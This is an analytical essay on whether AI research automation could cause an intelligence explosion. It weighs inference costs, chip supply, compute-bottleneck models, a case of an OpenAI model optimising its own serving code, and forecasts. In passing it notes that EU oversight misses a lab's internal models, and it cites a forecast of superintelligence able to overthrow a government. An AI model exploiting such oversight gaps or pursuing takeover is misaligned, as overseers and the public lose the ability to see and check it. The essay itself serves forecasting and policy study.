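Ord's 2025 essay for Forethought gives a rule of thumb for comparing pretraining and inference compute. A tenfold increase in inference counts 0.7 times as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining, so it is equivalent to about five times as much pretraining. Using 100 times as much inference therefore matches about 25 times as much pretraining. To match a model with 100 times the pretraining, a lab would need about 700 times the inference.

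The no-singularity argument assumes that nearly all the gains come from inference. That was reasonable when Ord wrote, since bigger pretraining runs had disappointed. It is less reasonable now that OpenAI's base models are improving much faster and newer models reach old scores with fewer tokens. Still, the newest abilities tend to appear first at very high spending, as when OpenAI used ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. So a weaker version of the claim still holds, that new abilities are expensive at first.

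### How limited is the supply of chips?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, capacity would be about 36 times as large in three years, so the limit it sets still leaves a lot of room for growth.

Better AI could also raise the limit. It earns more revenue, which pays for more chips to develop even better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but expect it to work more slowly than improvements in software. But the loop could weaken. Local opposition in the United States ended at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the economy may eventually be too small to pay for ever larger investments.

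Over a year or two, then, it seems fair to assume that AI can't do much about the supply of chips. Most economists who study a fast explosion make the same assumption and ask whether one could happen anyway.

### How many copies could run?

A lab that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run many copies of it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the number in the millions. Ord (2025) calculates in an October 2025 version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if the model owes its ability to 100 times more inference per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once as they could with an equally capable model that needed no extra inference.

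The lab could instead keep all the copies and run each one 100 times slower. Amodei estimated that AI works at 10 to 100 times human speed, so the slowed copies would work at 0.1 to 1 times human speed.

Ord points out that each tenfold increase in inference can make a system up to ten times as expensive to use, so the first human-level systems may cost more than employing the people they could replace. Researchers could then study these systems, and governments could see demonstrations, before the systems had much effect on the wider economy.

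This is a good argument about the economy but a weaker one about research inside a lab, which doesn't need millions of copies. The invented lab from the previous section used 30,000 of its 100,000 chips to help its researchers. If one chip runs one copy at human speed, the lab has 30,000 copies working all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000.

| | Copies running | Equivalent full-time researchers |
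|---|---|---|
| Without extra inference | 30,000 | 131,000 |
| With 100 times the inference | 300 | 1,300 |

An extra 1,300 researchers would be a large department at any AI company. They may also be less useful than they sound, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. METR gives a similar explanation, with an apple-picking analogy, for why a second agent adds little.

The scarcity may not last either. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, which would erase the 100-fold penalty in two to three years. Some of that fall comes from newer chips, so a lab that kept the same chips would have to wait longer.

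### Inference that a lab pays for once

Ord also considers the possibility that labs use the extra inference mostly to train better models, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. Each round of that training took 25,000 games, and by Ord's count there were about 1,160 rounds.

The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol. Without searching through possible moves, the final network still had a rating of 3,055, which is professional strength. DeepMind had used inference for search during training, and the network kept much of the benefit when it ran without search.

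If this worked for language models, a lab could run many copies of the improved model, so the best systems wouldn't have to be expensive or few. Ord cautioned that the gains might level off quickly, that each round might need a bigger model, or that the engineering might take years. As of October 2025, no lab was known to have succeeded.

Outsiders might not notice if it did work. Ord observes that the EU's rules for the most powerful models require oversight only once a company puts a model on the European market. A company could make its best internal model much more capable without anyone outside knowing.

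### Can research speed up on a fixed number of chips?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe the classic version of an intelligence explosion as a feedback loop that runs through software, so it needs no new chips. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues from past data that this loop could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, where each new improvement takes more work than the last.

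The main objection is that AI research depends on experiments, and experiments need chips. A million brilliant AI researchers would soon be waiting for the same computers. How much this would slow them down depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Economists have a standard formula for this kind of problem, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

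Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for research, and L is the research labour, whether people or AI do it. All three equal 1 today. α is the weight on compute, which Forethought sets at 0.5, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, a shortage of either input limits progress, so while K stays at 1, Y can't rise above α^(1/ρ) however large L becomes.

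Suppose K stays at 1 and AI multiplies research labour. The table shows how many times faster software would improve than today.

| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 10,000 times | 5.3 | 15 | 100 | 3,200 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | 320,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

Epoch AI's position is close to the first column. It took an estimate from American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and concluded that an explosion driven by software alone would die out before efficiency improved tenfold. Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. The last column uses an estimate from the labs, described below.

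The ceiling is also very sensitive to α, the weight on compute. With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is about 20 if α is 0.3 and about 2.4 if α is 0.7. Nobody has a good measurement of α for an AI lab.

Even in the pessimistic column, software progress would initially run at 5.7 times today's pace, or nearly six years of progress in one year. It would then slow down as ideas became harder to find, so it isn't an explosion, but that difference might matter little to people living through that year.

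Forethought gives many reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure. Factory studies typically cover about twofold variation in the ratio of workers to machines, while the table applies the formula to a millionfold change. The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

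More efficient algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the best models matter, and those grow as the models do. Forethought replies that training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is the most convincing reply because it rests on past evidence. It rules out a severe bottleneck better than a mild one, because the rapid growth in labs' staff could have hidden a mild one.

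Forethought puts the chance of a software explosion at 10–40%, counting only cases where effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year on the same hardware. It calls the analysis a rough research note. The width of the range is probably the most informative part of the estimate.

### One set of data, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and compute replace each other in AI research. They describe the improvement of algorithms as

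rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the current quality of the algorithms and F is research effort, which combines labour and compute using the formula above. θ is a constant. φ shows whether past progress makes the next improvement easier or harder, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.

If labour can easily replace compute, F grows with the number of AI researchers, and an explosion only needs φ + λ to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu think is at least possible. If labour can't replace compute, F has an upper limit, and an explosion needs φ alone to exceed 1. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

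To find out which case applies, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a lab that can substitute compute for employees will buy much more compute per employee. The size of that response gives the elasticity of substitution, σ, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ.

The main estimate, in the last column of the table, was σ = 2.58, so labour and compute replace each other easily. Replacing raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the best models lowered the estimate to −0.10. That is effectively zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to employees, while a full-size experiment became more expensive.

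The data can't show which of the two versions is right. They include only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab in every year spent a third as much compute on research as on training. That assumption weakens the second version most, because it more or less fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, concluded that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise and that researchers should run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab could randomly give some of its teams more staff and others more compute. An easier option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No lab has published results from such an experiment or survey.

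### AI that makes itself cheaper to run

A real, small-scale example of the software loop occurred in July 2026. OpenAI attributed its price cuts partly to GPT-5.6 Sol's work on its own serving code. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes two parts of that work in detail.

The 20% cut in serving cost came from Sol's work on kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on the chips. The gain of over 15% in token generation came from Sol's draft model, a small model that predicts the next few tokens for the large one to check in a single pass. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model, started the training, and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable.

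If the two gains multiply, the same chips can produce about 44% more tokens, which is roughly half a doubling. OpenAI could use the extra tokens to serve customers or to run more copies of Sol on further improvements. OpenAI accurately describes this as a tighter feedback loop. For comparison, Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, cut language model training time by 1%.

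But this doesn't show that the loop is accelerating. OpenAI says the work was part of a human-led process, and it reported only one round of gains, so there is no later round to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that no model in the family reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. Kernel gains are also limited. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that a kernel that is already 50% efficient can at most double its efficiency. They expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work that are easy to check, and progress then slows until AI can improve the rest.

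### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop would need to be, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They reason as follows:

1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also grown about threefold a year. So each further gain of a given size needs a matching increase in effort.
2. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about 6.5 points.
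3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must make research about 2.7 times as productive. That works out at roughly 15% per point.

Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. That is about 9% for each of the 16 points Claude gained after its coding agent launched in February 2025. At that rate, the 6.5 points would make research only about 1.8 times as productive, so each round of progress would be smaller than the one before.

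Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But they also think the return per point is rising. OpenAI says the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. That share must have been 1% or less at the start, so the 2024 figures behind much of this calculation are for labs that barely used AI in their research.

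Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits the loop into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. Neither can replace the other, just as no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

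The strongest form of the scarcity argument is that a lab that can do new research tasks only by using 100 times as much compute has gained capability, but is very inefficient at the tasks where it now needs efficiency.

Tadepalli estimates how many times capability and efficiency each double when total research effort doubles. Both numbers must exceed 1 for an explosion. The estimate is 3.45 for capability, based on the length of tasks in METR's tests, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency is therefore the likely bottleneck. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

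The cases between an explosion and none also matter, and the 49% leaves them out. Suppose AI does all the research, its copies never duplicate one another's work, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, where r is the efficiency number.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings (a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
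| 0.45 | 6 months | 14 months | 33 months | About 1,800 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.07 | 6 months | 5.7 months | 5.5 months | 4.1 years |
| 2.52 | 6 months | 3.9 months | 2.6 months | 1.4 years |

Tadepalli's central estimate meets the definition of an explosion, but for the first few years it would be hard to distinguish from steady growth. Only estimates in the upper part of the range look like what most people mean by a singularity.

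Tadepalli also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so the 49% chance assumes that compute never becomes a bottleneck. Anyone who takes that bottleneck seriously should lower the estimate.

### An explosion behind the price list

If the loop did become strong enough inside a lab that sells four tiers, the lab would have to decide who gets its best model first. If a million output tokens from that model are worth more in research than the $40 customers pay for them, the lab should keep the model for research.

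Customers would still get new models during an intelligence explosion. The lab could take the internal model produced by the explosion, distil it into smaller ones and sell those at several prices. From outside, this would look like the tiered pattern in the forecast, with regular releases and falling prices.

Some of this already happens on a small scale, since OpenAI and Anthropic have had better models internally than the ones they sold. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said he expected labs to move compute from serving customers to training as self-improvement gets closer. He also estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were getting about a third of the AI compute coming online in 2026, so they would have a lot of it to move.

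The price cuts of November 2026 are mild evidence that labs are not hoarding chips yet. A lab that badly wanted chips for research would have little reason to attract more demand by making its top model cheaper. The evidence is only mild because the top model on sale may be well behind the one used for research.

### What do forecasters expect?

These forecasts are about different events, so the percentages can't be ranked against each other.

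| Forecaster | Date | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in a METR study | August 2025 | Growth in effective compute triples by 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters in the same study | August 2025 | The same | 8% |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder | May 2026 | AI can build its own successor without help by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |
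| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI researcher | November 2026 | The same | Over 50% |

Cunningham and colleagues report the first three. Christiano's comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The last two come from a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

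Erdil's view is the most useful of these for the forecast about tiers, because Erdil doubts there will be a fast explosion but doesn't think AI will stall. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Erdil also co-wrote the research that Whitfill and Wu cite for the view that returns to software research might be high enough for an explosion, and still gives an explosion a 20% chance within about two years. Both debaters agreed that the gap between 20% and 50% wasn't huge.

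Dwarkesh Patel's AI timelines became much shorter in 2026. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) argued that labs were paying to build skills into their models one at a time, which would be pointless if AI that learns the way people do were close. Early in 2026, Patel would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

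Patel changed position after watching how fast AI improved in fields where a computer can check the answer, and considering what that implied for AI research. The essay also cites METR's assessment after three months inside Anthropic as evidence that AI is already speeding up progress there. How much this proves depends on how much of AI research a computer can check. A computer can easily check whether a kernel is faster, but not whether a new kind of training will prove useful in two years. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that models lack basic learning abilities and can't simply take over office work.

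Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, made the best-known sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to reorganise work around new tools, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This limit does not depend on chips or the price of inference. Early evidence supports it. In a survey of over 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

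Slow adoption is a better reason to expect a slow effect on the economy than to expect slow progress inside a lab. An AI company is one organisation with every reason to use its own product, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase took only six months. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while its abilities in the wider economy, where results are harder to check, grow at an ordinary pace.
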